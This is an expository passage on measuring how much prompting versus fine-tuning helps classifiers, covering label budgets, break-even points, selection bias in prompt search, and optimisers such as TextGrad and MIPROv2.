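Labels can also serve as a unit for measuring how much a prompt helps. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) fine-tuned two versions of the encoder RoBERTa-large, one with an ordinary classification layer and one that answered a fill-in-the-blank prompt. They trained both on increasing numbers of examples, from 10 to the whole dataset, and plotted each version's accuracy against the number of labels.

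At any given accuracy, the horizontal distance between the curves is the number of labels that the prompt saves. Le Scao and Rush averaged this distance over the range of accuracies that both versions reached, by dividing the area between the curves by the height of the range:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{1}{a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}} \int_{a_{\text{low}}}^{a_{\text{high}}} \left[ n_{\text{layer}}(a) - n_{\text{prompt}}(a) \right] da$$

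Here *n*(*a*) is the number of labels that a version needs to reach accuracy *a*. Suppose the version with a classification layer needs 400 labels to reach 70% and 1,000 to reach 80%, while the prompted version needs 100 and 500. The prompt then saves 300 labels at 70% and 500 at 80%. If the saving grows evenly in between, the prompt is worth 400 labels on average.

On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt was worth about 3,500 labels. It was worth about 750 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and about 280 on RTE, a smaller dataset with a similar task to MNLI. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the prompt hurt performance, by the equivalent of about 420 labels.

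Both versions were fine-tuned, so these figures measure how much a prompt helps a model that will be trained anyway. They don't measure how many labels a company saves by prompting instead of fine-tuning. The benefit did not always depend on the meaning of the answer words. When the researchers replaced answers such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, the prompt's benefit on MNLI fell by the equivalent of only 150 labels, and the uncertainty was larger than that.

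A researcher can measure how much a prompt helps a frozen model by counting the labelled examples a trained model needs to match it. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) made a similar comparison on 32 tabular datasets. It tested five prompted models that saw no examples against TabPFN-3 Plus, a model specialised in tables, which got 16 labelled examples. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5, the four larger language models scored between 0.65 and 0.71, and TabPFN-3 Plus scored 0.75. The paper calls the four models comparable to TabPFN-3 Plus, but their lower scores mean that, on average, a prompt replaced somewhat fewer than 16 labelled examples.

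### Break-even points

The break-even point is the number of labelled examples at which a fine-tuned model overtakes a prompted one. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured it on eight datasets. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on increasing numbers of labelled examples and compared them with six prompted models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning on few examples gives erratic results, so they repeated each fine-tuning experiment 100 times with different random choices. They repeated the prompting experiments 20 times, or 10 for GPT-4o mini.

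They report two break-even points for each comparison, measured in labelled examples. At the lower one, the fine-tuned model's average macro-F1 overtakes the prompted model's. At the higher one, the fine-tuned model still scores better after the researchers subtract one standard deviation from its average and add one to the prompted model's. The higher number is more useful to a company that trains its encoder only once, because a single run may score below average. The table gives both numbers for the best model of each type.

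| Dataset | Classes | Zero-shot, average | Zero-shot, with variance | Few-shot, average | Few-shot, with variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, types of question | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 | 600 |
| SNIPS, requests to an assistant | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 | never |
| AG News, news topics | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 | 800 |
| DBPedia, types of entity | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| SST-2, film-review phrases | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
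| MRPC, paraphrases | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 | 700 |
| CoLA, grammatical sentences | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 | never |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 | never |

The break-even figure of 100 labels in the paper's subtitle summarises results over all the models and datasets, so it is a poor guide to any one task. The eight zero-shot break-even points range from 30 to 4,250 labels, with a median of 195 and a mean of 680. Demonstrations generally raise the break-even point, though the few-shot figures slightly overstate how well prompting does, because the researchers reported whichever number of demonstrations had worked best.

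Newer results suggest the opposite of the table, which seems to show that a fine-tuned model catches up sooner when there are more classes. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compares two trained models with zero-shot Jev. Jev's input included a short name and a one-sentence description of every class, which the researchers wrote before they ran any model. Using budgets of 100 labels or more, they trained DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder, and Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model that they fine-tuned with low-rank updates. They counted a trained model as better than Jev only when the whole 95% confidence interval for its macro-F1 minus Jev's was above zero.

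| Dataset | Classes | Jev's macro-F1 | Labels for DeBERTa to overtake | Labels for Qwen3.5-4B to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, hate speech | 3 | 0.514 | 100 to 250 | 100 or fewer |
| FPB, financial sentiment | 3 | 0.752 | 250 to 500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6, types of question | 6 | 0.922 | 1,000 to 2,500 | 500 to 2,500 |
| HWU64, requests to an assistant | 64 | 0.908 | 2,500 to 5,000 | 500 to 2,500 |
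| CLINC150, requests to an assistant | 150 | 0.978 | not reached with 14,939 | 500 to 2,500 |

For question types, Pecher and colleagues put the break-even point at 30 labels, while Iqbal and colleagues put it above 1,000. Iqbal and colleagues' stricter criterion explains only part of the difference, since even DeBERTa's average score did not pass Jev's until about 765 labels. Jev is also a newer model, and its input described each class, while Pecher and colleagues' prompts gave only the class names. The break-even point depends on both systems being compared, so it changes when either one improves.

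The number of classes probably doesn't explain how many labels DeBERTa needed. It needed the fewest on hate speech, where Jev was weakest, and the most on CLINC150, where Jev had almost no room to improve. More classes do mean fewer examples of each, though. At 100 labels, 50 of CLINC150's 150 classes had no training example, and DeBERTa trailed Jev by 76 points. On the two datasets of requests to an assistant, the researchers made the task easier by giving every system a shortlist of 18 to 22 classes that always included the right one, which a system sorting a real inbox wouldn't have.

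Break-even points vary just as much outside sentence classification. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) evaluates a model that marks personal data in text. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, overtook that model after fine-tuning on 100 labels in French, German and Spanish, but needed about 500 on synthetic English text and about 1,000 on synthetic medical text.

### Uncounted labels on the fine-tuned side

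The label count reported for a fine-tuned model can also leave out some of the labelled examples used. In their main curves, Iqbal and colleagues trained a DeBERTa on "100 labels", but they also used a full development set to choose its learning rate and checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). For financial sentiment, that set held 775 examples, so the total was 875 labels.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with every label counted in the budget, using 80% for training and 20% for these choices. With 100 labels in total, DeBERTa's macro-F1 on financial sentiment fell from 64.3 to 51.0. The ranges in which DeBERTa overtook Jev stayed the same on all five datasets, because the budgets at that point were large enough that training on fewer labels made little difference. Qwen3.5-4B, however, no longer overtook Jev on CLINC150. The rerun also changed how long the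 models trained, so these differences aren't due only to how the labels were counted.

Perez and colleagues found the same problem in ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a language model on 32 examples and was then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE. Its developers had used validation data to decide when to stop training and how many words to mask. With the best of 16 combinations of these two settings, ADAPET averaged 77.2. When Perez and colleagues chose the combination by cross-validation on the 32 examples, it averaged 73.0, slightly below the average for a random combination. The earlier methods it had seemed to beat scored 74.1 and 76.8. A preliminary analysis suggested that choosing better-than-average settings would take several thousand examples.

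So a fine-tuned model with a published budget of 32 or 100 labels deserves the same suspicion as a "zero-shot" prompt. The safest approach for a very small budget is to use standard settings without tuning them, roughly as Schick and Schütze did on RAFT.

### A prompt that cost 500 labels

Suppose the company's analyst gave 500 labelled messages to a prompt optimiser, a program that rewrites the instruction to raise its score on labelled data. The optimised prompt scores 84% on the test set. It contains no demonstrations, so the analyst reports that the company got 84% without training data.

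Those 500 labels exceed the average zero-shot break-even point on all but one (BoolQ) of the eight datasets that Pecher and colleagues tested. When variance is taken into account, they exceed the break-even point on four datasets and equal it on MRPC. So on most of these tasks, a company with 500 labels could have beaten the zero-shot prompt by fine-tuning a small encoder.

That doesn't mean the encoder could have beaten the optimised prompt. Pecher and colleagues used a single prompt format for all their models, developed by hand on Mistral 7B, and did not optimise it for each model and dataset. Optimising it would raise the prompted score and push the break-even point up, perhaps by a lot. They acknowledge this and recommend optimising the prompt for each model in a fair comparison. Their results show that 500 labels were enough to justify testing the encoder properly, but we would need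 to run that test to find out which system performs better.

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* ran that kind of trial on 13 set-ups from published research, in each of which a specialised method beat zero-shot Jev. It measured how much of the gap other approaches could close with 500 training labels and a validation set.

| Use of the labels | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoders | 59% |
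| Optimised questions to Jev, with calibration | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned with LoRA | 97% |

Optimising the questions used the labels at least as well as fine-tuning a small encoder, so the analyst's choice was reasonable. Fine-tuning a large open model was better than either. The questions also benefited from some training, since a small logistic regression turned Jev's answers into the final prediction. If the company's encoder was trained on fewer than 500 messages, its 83% is weak evidence about which approach makes better use of labels. The analyst should retrain it on all 500, taking any validation examples from those 500, and fine-tune an open language model on them as well.

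### Labels that are hard to count

Some prompts contain what their writers learned from labelled data, even though no program ever scored the prompts on that data. The original release of RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned documents, had no category definitions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* supplied them as part of an audit of all 400,000 documents. A prompt that includes such definitions has no demonstrations and may never have been tuned, but its writer knows things about the labels that a newcomer wouldn't.

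A single sentence can convey a labelling convention learned from labelled examples. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* examined a hate-speech dataset in which annotators had used the class "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups, even if the posts called for no violence. Jev applied the class name literally and assigned it to 85 test posts, while the annotators had assigned it to 150. The study collected 65 sentences stating such conventions from questions that an optimiser had written using labelled data. Adding these sentences to the original zero-shot questions raised scores by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). Anyone could add them to a new prompt and call it zero-shot, even though the sentences were derived using labelled data.

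It seems fair to include in the label budget any labelled messages the author read to work out such a sentence, and to add nothing if the sentence comes from the annotators' instructions. The company's analyst may have sorted customer messages for years and be unable to say how many. In that case the best the analyst can do is disclose this experience, or ask a colleague who has seen only the class definitions to write a second prompt. The difference between the two prompts' scores would give a rough idea of how much the experience helped.

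Refining a prompt by trial and error can use labels even without a labelled dataset. An analyst who reads 50 of the model's answers, notices which are wrong and rewrites the prompt has in effect labelled 50 messages. Perez and colleagues count this as human supervision. They also warn against borrowing settings from earlier work on the same benchmark, because those researchers may have tuned them on its validation data. A prompt copied from a paper can likewise depend on labelled examples used to develop it.

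Retrieval can also make the label budget look smaller than it is. The program searches a pool of labelled texts and puts only those most similar to the new message in the prompt. Bodner used at most 20 examples per prompt, which raised Jev's accuracy by 7.7 points on items that the study had not used before. But some of the pools held 100 labels per class. For a task with 150 classes, that would be 15,000 labelled texts, and all of them count towards the budget because the search could have picked any of them. With 100 labels per class, a combination of simple local models scored 0.7 points below the retrieval prompt (90% interval from 1.6 points below to 0.1 above). Someone who counted only the 20 examples in the prompt would have compared the retrieval prompt with a classifier trained on 20 labels and found a much larger lead.

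## Prompt search and the bias from choosing the best score

The label budget doesn't show how hard someone searched for a prompt. With 300 labelled messages, the company's analyst can compare two prompts or two hundred. The best of two hundred will usually score higher than the best of two, even if all the prompts are equally good. A prompt search budget is everything that goes into choosing a prompt: the candidates tried, the labels used to score them, the model calls, the money and people's time.

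### Units of search

These units are not interchangeable. According to the documentation of DSPy, an open-source library for optimising prompts, a typical simple run costs about $2 and takes about ten minutes, but the cost can range from a few cents to tens of dollars. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* estimates that the GEPA optimiser needs about 1,330 model calls for a light run on a task with two prompts and 100 examples. The cost of those calls depends on the model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on the same puzzles, and the cost of a thousand calls ranged from 4 cents to $9.16. Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor was slightly cheaper per call than GPT-5.6 Luna but took four times as long to answer.

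The number of calls also doesn't show how the search used them. Scoring 20 prompts on 50 messages each takes 1,000 calls, and so does scoring 5 prompts on 200 messages each, but luck affects the best score much more in the first search.

Human time is the hardest to count because an experienced person may need fewer trials. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) tried to match a question-answering model's published score by testing random settings. They found that this would take an average of 55 trials and 18 days on a graphics processor. They suspect that the model's developers had combined intuition with extensive tuning, neither of which the developers reported.

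### The expected best score

Dodge and colleagues studied hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. They proposed that researchers report the best score they would expect after one trial, two trials and so on, instead of only the best score they found. Choosing a prompt for a frozen model is the same kind of problem, because a developer tries several prompts and keeps the one with the best validation score.

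Let *V* be the validation score of a randomly chosen candidate. The best of *k* candidates is at most *v* only if all *k* are, which happens with probability *P*(*V* ≤ *v*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The expected best score is therefore

$$E[\text{best of } k] = \sum_v v\left[P(V \le v)^k - P(V < v)^k\right]$$

Suppose the analyst's five prompts score 78, 80, 81, 82 and 84%. The formula gives 81% for one trial, 82.1% for two and 83.3% for five. The figures for two and five trials are slightly low because the formula allows the same prompt to come up more than once. Averaging the better score over all ten pairs of different prompts gives 82.4% for two trials. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) pointed out this bias and derived an unbiased estimator. However, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues,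 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better.

The winner of a comparison can depend on the number of trials. In the 2019 paper, Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a small neural network on film-review sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score with fewer than ten trials, but the neural network overtook it with more. Readers often couldn't check whether a result depended on the number of trials, since only 10% of a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference reported that number.

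The expected best score measures search effort, but it is still a validation score. It rises with more trials partly because a longer search finds better candidates and partly because it finds candidates that score well on the validation set by chance.

### How choosing the best inflates a score

Suppose the analyst writes 20 prompts, and each of them would classify 82% of customer messages correctly in the long run. On a sample of *n* messages, a prompt with true accuracy *p* gets a score that varies around *p* with a standard error of

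$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a true accuracy of *p* = 0.82 and *n* = 1,000 test examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 1.2 percentage points. If several prompts all have this true accuracy, some will score above 82% by luck and others below, and the analyst picks the highest-scoring one.

If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the chance that all *k* scores lie less than *z* standard errors above the truth is Φ(*z*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution below *z*. The average position of the highest score is then

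$$m_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, \frac{d}{dz}\Phi(z)^k \, dz$$

For 20 prompts, $m_{20}$ is about 1.87, so the best score overstates the chosen prompt's accuracy by about 1.87 × 1.2 ≈ 2.3 points. Because of this selection bias, a prompt with a true accuracy of 82% appears to have 84.3%. If the analyst tried all 20 prompts on the 1,000 test messages and reported the best score, the company's 84% could easily come from a prompt that is slightly worse than the fine-tuned model.

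The table gives the selection bias in percentage points for prompts with a true accuracy of 82%. The normal approximation makes the figures for 100 messages up to half a point too high.

| Equally good prompts | $m_k$ | 100 messages | 300 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 2.7 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of prompts. On 1,000 messages, going from 20 prompts to 50 adds less than half a point. Halving the bias takes four times as many labels. Of the two searches that use 1,000 calls each, the one with 20 prompts on 50 messages has a bias of about 10 points, and the one with 5 prompts on 200 messages has a bias of about 3 points.

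Real prompts don't make independent errors. Twenty prompts for the same model will tend to fail on the same ambiguous messages, and an unusually easy sample will raise all their scores together. The analyst can't gain from luck that every prompt shares. If each pair of scores has correlation ρ, the bias shrinks by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If two prompts each misclassify 180 of the 1,000 messages and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 32 messages. If both are wrong on 143, the correlation between their errors is 0.75 and the bias halves, from 2.3 points to 1.1, so 2.3 points is an upper estimate for prompts that differ only in wording. The bias will be closer to 2.3 points if the prompts use different demonstrations or class definitions and fail on different messages.

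Real prompts also differ in quality, so a search can find a better one. Suppose the prompts' true accuracies average 82% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the same as the noise. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring of 20 prompts would score about 85.2% on average, and its true accuracy would be about 83.6%, so half of the apparent gain would be real.

The analyst can remove the bias by scoring the chosen prompt once on fresh labelled messages, because luck on the old messages doesn't carry over to new ones. This works only if the analyst accepts the result. Revising the prompt after a disappointing score turns the fresh messages into another validation set.

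Labels used in the prompt search still count toward the label budget, even when the final score comes from a fresh test set. Splitting the 1,000 messages into 500 for choosing the prompt and 500 for testing it avoids labelling more messages, but raises the standard error of the final score from 1.2 points to 1.7.

### TextGrad, an instruction optimiser

A prompt optimiser automates the search, so it can try dozens of candidates without anyone noticing how many. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an optimiser that rewrites instructions using a language model's written criticism. This criticism takes the place of the gradient, which in ordinary training shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss.

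Suppose the company's prompted model sorts "The kettle leaks, can I send it back?" under "technical faults", but the label is "returns". TextGrad would proceed as follows.

1. The program runs the current prompt on a small batch of training messages, including this one.
2. A second, usually stronger, model compares each answer with the label and writes a criticism of the answer.
3. The second model receives the prompt, the answer and the criticism, and explains how the prompt should change.
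4. The program joins the comments from the whole batch, and the second model writes a new prompt that takes them into account.
5. The program scores the new prompt on the validation set and keeps it only if it beats the previous one.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-4o to improve prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo over 12 rounds, each using three training examples. On Object Counting, where the model adds up the items in a short text, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. They drew the examples from 50 training questions and scored candidate prompts on 100 validation questions. The search used at most 136 labels, 100 of them only to choose between prompts.

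*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a prompt optimiser learns from its mistakes on particular examples, as the comparison with gradients suggests. The researchers gave the optimiser wrong answers as labels. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations, with 30 training examples per task. The wrong labels did not significantly lower final accuracy on any of the three tasks. The researchers think optimisers mostly find general instructions, such as to reason step by step or keep the answer short, and rarely learn anything from a particular question.

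In the same experiments, asking the model to improve the prompt without giving it any examples produced significant gains on the science questions and the arithmetic. The optimiser did better than this rewrite on the arithmetic and the logic puzzles. To measure what the labels contributed, an analyst should therefore compare the optimised prompt with a rewrite that used none.

Choosing between candidates on a validation set also did not significantly help in most of these experiments. This is weak evidence that validation has no benefit, because the researchers ran each version with validation only five times, too few to reliably detect even a fairly large one.

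### MIPROv2, which also selects demonstrations

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, an optimiser that searches for an instruction and a set of demonstrations together. The DSPy documentation describes the current version, MIPROv2.

MIPROv2 first collects demonstrations by running the starting prompt on random training examples and keeping those that the model answers correctly, along with any reasoning the model wrote. It combines these with ordinary labelled examples to make several candidate sets. A language model then writes candidate instructions using a summary of the data, some of the demonstrations and a random tip such as "be concise".

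The program then searches for a good combination. With 10 instructions and 10 sets of demonstrations, there would be 100 combinations, and scoring all of them on every validation example would take many model calls. MIPROv2 instead scores one combination at a time on a small batch, by default 35 validation examples. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict which combinations are worth trying next. Every few trials, the program takes the combination with the best average score across its batches and scores it on the full validation set. At the end, it returns the combination with the highest score on the full set.

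That final validation score is the highest of several, so it has the selection bias described above. DSPy's developers recommend at least 200 examples for long runs to prevent overfitting.

The studies discussed here gave the two optimisers very different budgets. The last column counts every label that the search could have used.

| Study | Optimiser | Candidates or trials | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
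| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, Object Counting | TextGrad | 12 | up to 136 |
| Sadjoli and colleagues | TextGrad | 24 | up to 220 |
| Sadjoli and colleagues | MIPROv2 | "light" preset | up to 500 |
| Aali and colleagues | MIPROv2 | 13 | 70 to 9,147 |
| Lesort and colleagues | MIPROv2 | about 27 | 559 |

### Changes in model rankings

Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, tested whether models would rank differently if each had its own optimised prompt. They used five unnamed models from 2024 and eight datasets, five of them internal to SAP, the software company where most of the researchers work. They optimised the instruction for each model and dataset with TextGrad.

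Kendall's tau between the model rankings before and after prompt optimisation averaged 0.23 over the eight datasets. Tau is 1 if the order stays the same, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the order reverses. Five models form ten pairs, so a tau of 0.23 means that about six pairs kept their order and four switched. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Model B led with the original prompt at 85.0%, while Model D had 81.3%. After optimisation, Model D led by 93.0% to 89.7%.

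Part of D's improvement came from where it put its answer, not from better mathematics. The scoring program took the last number in each reply as the answer. In one example D correctly worked out that 91 trees were left, but ended with "after 10 years", so the program recorded 10. A better scoring program would have given D credit for this answer without any prompt search. The optimised prompt told the model to put its final answer at the end, which fits the view of Melcer and colleagues that optimisers mainly fix formats and general habits.

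The mean of 0.23 probably exaggerates how much prompts matter. The researchers ran each optimisation only once and didn't measure how much the ranking would change between two test samples with the same prompt. On GSM8K, all five models started within 4.4 points of one another, and each score had a standard error of about 2 points, so noise alone could reorder them. The Text-to-SQL test also included the training examples, and the results table repeats the optimised GSM8K scores in the MMLU rows. Leaving out Text-to-SQL and MMLU raises the mean only to 0.25.

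The dataset most like the company's inbox contains requests to a digital assistant, each labelled with one of three classes. On this dataset, the correlation was 0.95, and optimisation raised accuracy by only 0.6 points on average. A long search may not help much on a simple classification task with clear classes.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, looked more closely at which changes to a prompt matter. They cite 2024 work by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, who found that paraphrasing an instruction changed models' scores and rankings. Aali and colleagues tested six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a benchmarking framework that usually gives every model the same simple prompt. They compared HELM's prompt with four alternatives, two of which came from optimisers (MIPROv2 and a random search over demonstrations).

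| Prompt | Mean accuracy | Extra tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's prompt | 60.5% | 0 |
| Same instruction in DSPy's template | 61.4% | 138 |
| Template plus step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% | 164 |
| Average of the two optimisers | 66.3% | about 1,780 |

Almost the whole gain came from asking the model to reason step by step, which requires no labels. The optimisers added 0.1 points on average and lengthened the prompts about ten times as much as the plain step-by-step version did. The study's headline gain of 6 points uses the method with the best test score for each model, which introduces some selection bias. The bias is small here, because using the step-by-step prompt for every model improves scores by 5.7 points.

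The rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model used its best prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% with the best prompts. Claude would also have led, by 79.7% to 76.2%, if both models had used the same step-by-step prompt. Similarly, GPT-4o clearly overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash on GSM8K with the best prompts, and would also have led if both had used the same step-by-step prompt. These examples show that a poor shared prompt can give a misleading ranking, but not that each model needs its own prompt.

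An optimiser can also make a prompt worse. On MMLU-Pro, MIPROv2 had only 35 training and 35 validation examples, and its prompt for Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5%, compared with 68.5% for plain step-by-step reasoning. The standard error with 35 examples is about 8 points, so the search can easily select a bad prompt. Perez and colleagues' results with five examples, described earlier, are an extreme case.

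### Newer models on chess puzzles

Lesort and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison in October 2026 with several models released that year. They used 1,118 chess puzzles, half for optimising prompts and half for testing. The model receives the position and a list of legal moves and must choose one, so each move is a classification task with different options. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right. They ran six optimisers on eight models, three times each where possible, starting from a one-sentence instruction. A ninth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote the candidate prompts for the optimisers that needed them. The study cost about $800.

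| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser's mean | Significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | 5.9% | no |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% | yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% | yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.5% | no |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9% | 32.7% | no |

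Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained 7.6 points and overtook both GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark. Its cost per call, measured with the starting prompt, was about a tenth of theirs. The other three significant gains were about 2 points each and didn't change the models' ranking. In the table, Luna's best score from a changed prompt is below its starting score because two optimisers found no better prompt and returned the original. Across the study, 21 of the 141 optimisation runs left the prompt unchanged.

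The table reports the best of up to six optimisers, chosen by test score, so its gains are probably a little too large. The researchers also didn't adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons. With fewer than 50 combinations of model and optimiser, chance alone should produce two or three significant gains, but they found 14, so most are probably real.

Each optimiser used its recommended settings, so their search budgets were unequal. GEPA made about 3,400 scoring calls per run, while MIPROv2 tried about 27 combinations. GEPA's higher median gain is therefore only weak evidence that it is the better method.

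The researchers also had three of the optimised models play up to ten moves of real games against a chess engine. The average quality of their moves did not improve significantly, so an optimised prompt can raise a benchmark score without clearly improving the broader skill.

### Prompt search with reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. Since step-by-step instructions account for most of the gain in Aali and colleagues' study, such models should gain less from a better prompt. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this. In that study, o3 Mini, the only reasoning model tested, gained 2.3 points on average from its best prompt, while the other five gained between 4.8 and 12.6. In the chess study, Luna and Muse Spark wrote by far the longest outputs of the eight models, about 1,500 and 8,200 tokens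 per move, and neither improved significantly.

Three models is a small sample, and reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave very short answers to the chess puzzles and didn't improve significantly either. Sadjoli and colleagues tested no reasoning models.

The prompt can matter even when the average gain is small. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, o3 Mini rose from 57.6% to 66.6% when Aali and colleagues put the same instruction into DSPy's template. In the chess study, an optimiser that only adds demonstrations lowered Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%. Reasoning models seem to need less help from a prompt, but a badly chosen one can still lower their scores by many points.

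### One prompt for every model, or one each

A benchmark's designers have to decide whether to give every model the same prompt or optimise a prompt for each. HELM's designers chose simple, generic prompts because they wanted developers to build models that work without "model-specific incantations", as Aali and colleagues quote them. A common prompt also needs no labelled data for a prompt search and is easy for others to reproduce, but it may suit one model better than another.

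Sadjoli and colleagues argue for optimising each model's prompt, because companies do this before they deploy a model and want to know how well it can perform. However, the scores then also depend on the optimiser and its budget. The resulting prompts can also be poor choices for other models. In the chess study, the prompt with the largest gain lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. Aali and colleagues recommend that leaderboards report results under several prompts. They also warn that optimisation could encourage developers to game leaderboards that don't standardise the prompts, report search budgets or summarise results over several prompts.

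The better policy depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company choosing a system should optimise the prompt for each candidate model, with the same search budget, because it will use the model and prompt together. For a claim about capability, a small set of prompts shared by all models is better, as long as the prompts allow step-by-step reasoning and the scoring program accepts any clearly stated answer. The spread in scores across these prompts shows how much the ranking depends on wording.

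The company's analyst is choosing a system, so searching through 20 prompts is reasonable. The analyst should report the plain and tuned prompts' scores on the same fresh messages, along with how many prompts the search covered. If both scores are about 82%, the search found nothing useful, and the company can skip it when it next changes models.

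## Tuning one side more than the other

Suppose the company's analyst chose the best of 20 prompts but trained the encoder only once, with default settings. The prompted model's one-point lead might then come from the extra work on its prompt, even on fresh test messages. A few more training runs could put the encoder ahead.

Two systems have had equal tuning effort if neither would gain noticeably more than the other from further tuning. Nobody can observe this directly, so people usually count trials, labels or money instead. Two systems can be equal by one of these counts but unequal by another, or by the definition above.

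### Twenty prompts and twenty learning rates

Suppose the analyst has 300 labelled messages for building the two systems, and tries 20 prompts and 20 learning rates. A prompt needs no training, so the analyst can use all 300 messages to choose between prompts. The encoder has to learn from most of the messages, so the analyst trains it on 240 and uses the other 60 to choose the learning rate.

| Measure | 20 prompts | 20 learning rates |
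|---|---|---|
| Trials | 20 | 20 |
| Label budget | 300 | 300 |
| Computing cost | about $4 for 6,000 model calls | about $3 for 20 training runs |
| Human time | five hours of writing | a few minutes |
| Likely gain from more search | unknown | small |

The costs are based on a price of $600 per million messages, which is what Claude cost on SST-2 in the cost study described earlier, and on training runs of five minutes each on a graphics card that rents for $2 an hour.

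The two searches look equal in trials, labels and compute, but people spent far more time on the prompts. The encoder is still probably closer to its best possible score, because a learning rate is a single number, and as it rises, the score typically climbs to a peak and then falls. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found this pattern when it compared fine-tuning methods. Twenty values spread over the usual range will include one near the peak, although 60 validation messages may not be enough to identify it. Prompts don't lie on a scale like this, so twenty that differ only in tone could all lack the sentence that explains whether a leaking kettle is a return or a technical fault.

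The choice of which settings to tune can therefore matter more than the number of trials. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) re-examined a result in which Adam, a popular algorithm for updating a model's weights, had done worse than competing algorithms. Tuning only the initial learning rate reproduced the original ranking, but tuning the algorithms' other settings as well reversed it, or at least removed the differences.

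A shared time limit can also be unequal in practice. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examines comparisons between programs that select and tune models automatically. Three programs were given the same limit, but only two always stopped when they reached it, while the third, the study's own, could run past it. Reporting each program's actual running time is enough to reveal the problem.

The analyst could instead tune each side until the gains stop. For a learning rate, this means widening the range of values tried until scores get worse both above and below the best one. For prompts, the analyst can only stop after several new prompts in a row fail to raise the validation score by more than its noise, and the next one might still raise it a lot.

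The right measure of tuning effort depends on the claim. A company choosing a system should compare the money and staff time each one takes, because a system that is easy to tune deserves credit for that. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) makes the same argument about training algorithms. For a claim about methods, it is better to give both sides the same label budget, tune each until the gains stop, and report the trials and costs.

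### One learning rate for every method

Giving both sides identical settings is not equal effort either. LoRA, the low-rank update described earlier, has many variants whose developers report higher scores than the original. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 gave results at one fixed learning rate. They then tuned the original and nine variants separately on four models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights. One variant, PiSSA, worked best at about a tenth of the original's learning rate, so a shared rate could easily have favoured one of them. After tuning, the best scores of all ten methods were within 1 to 2% of one another.

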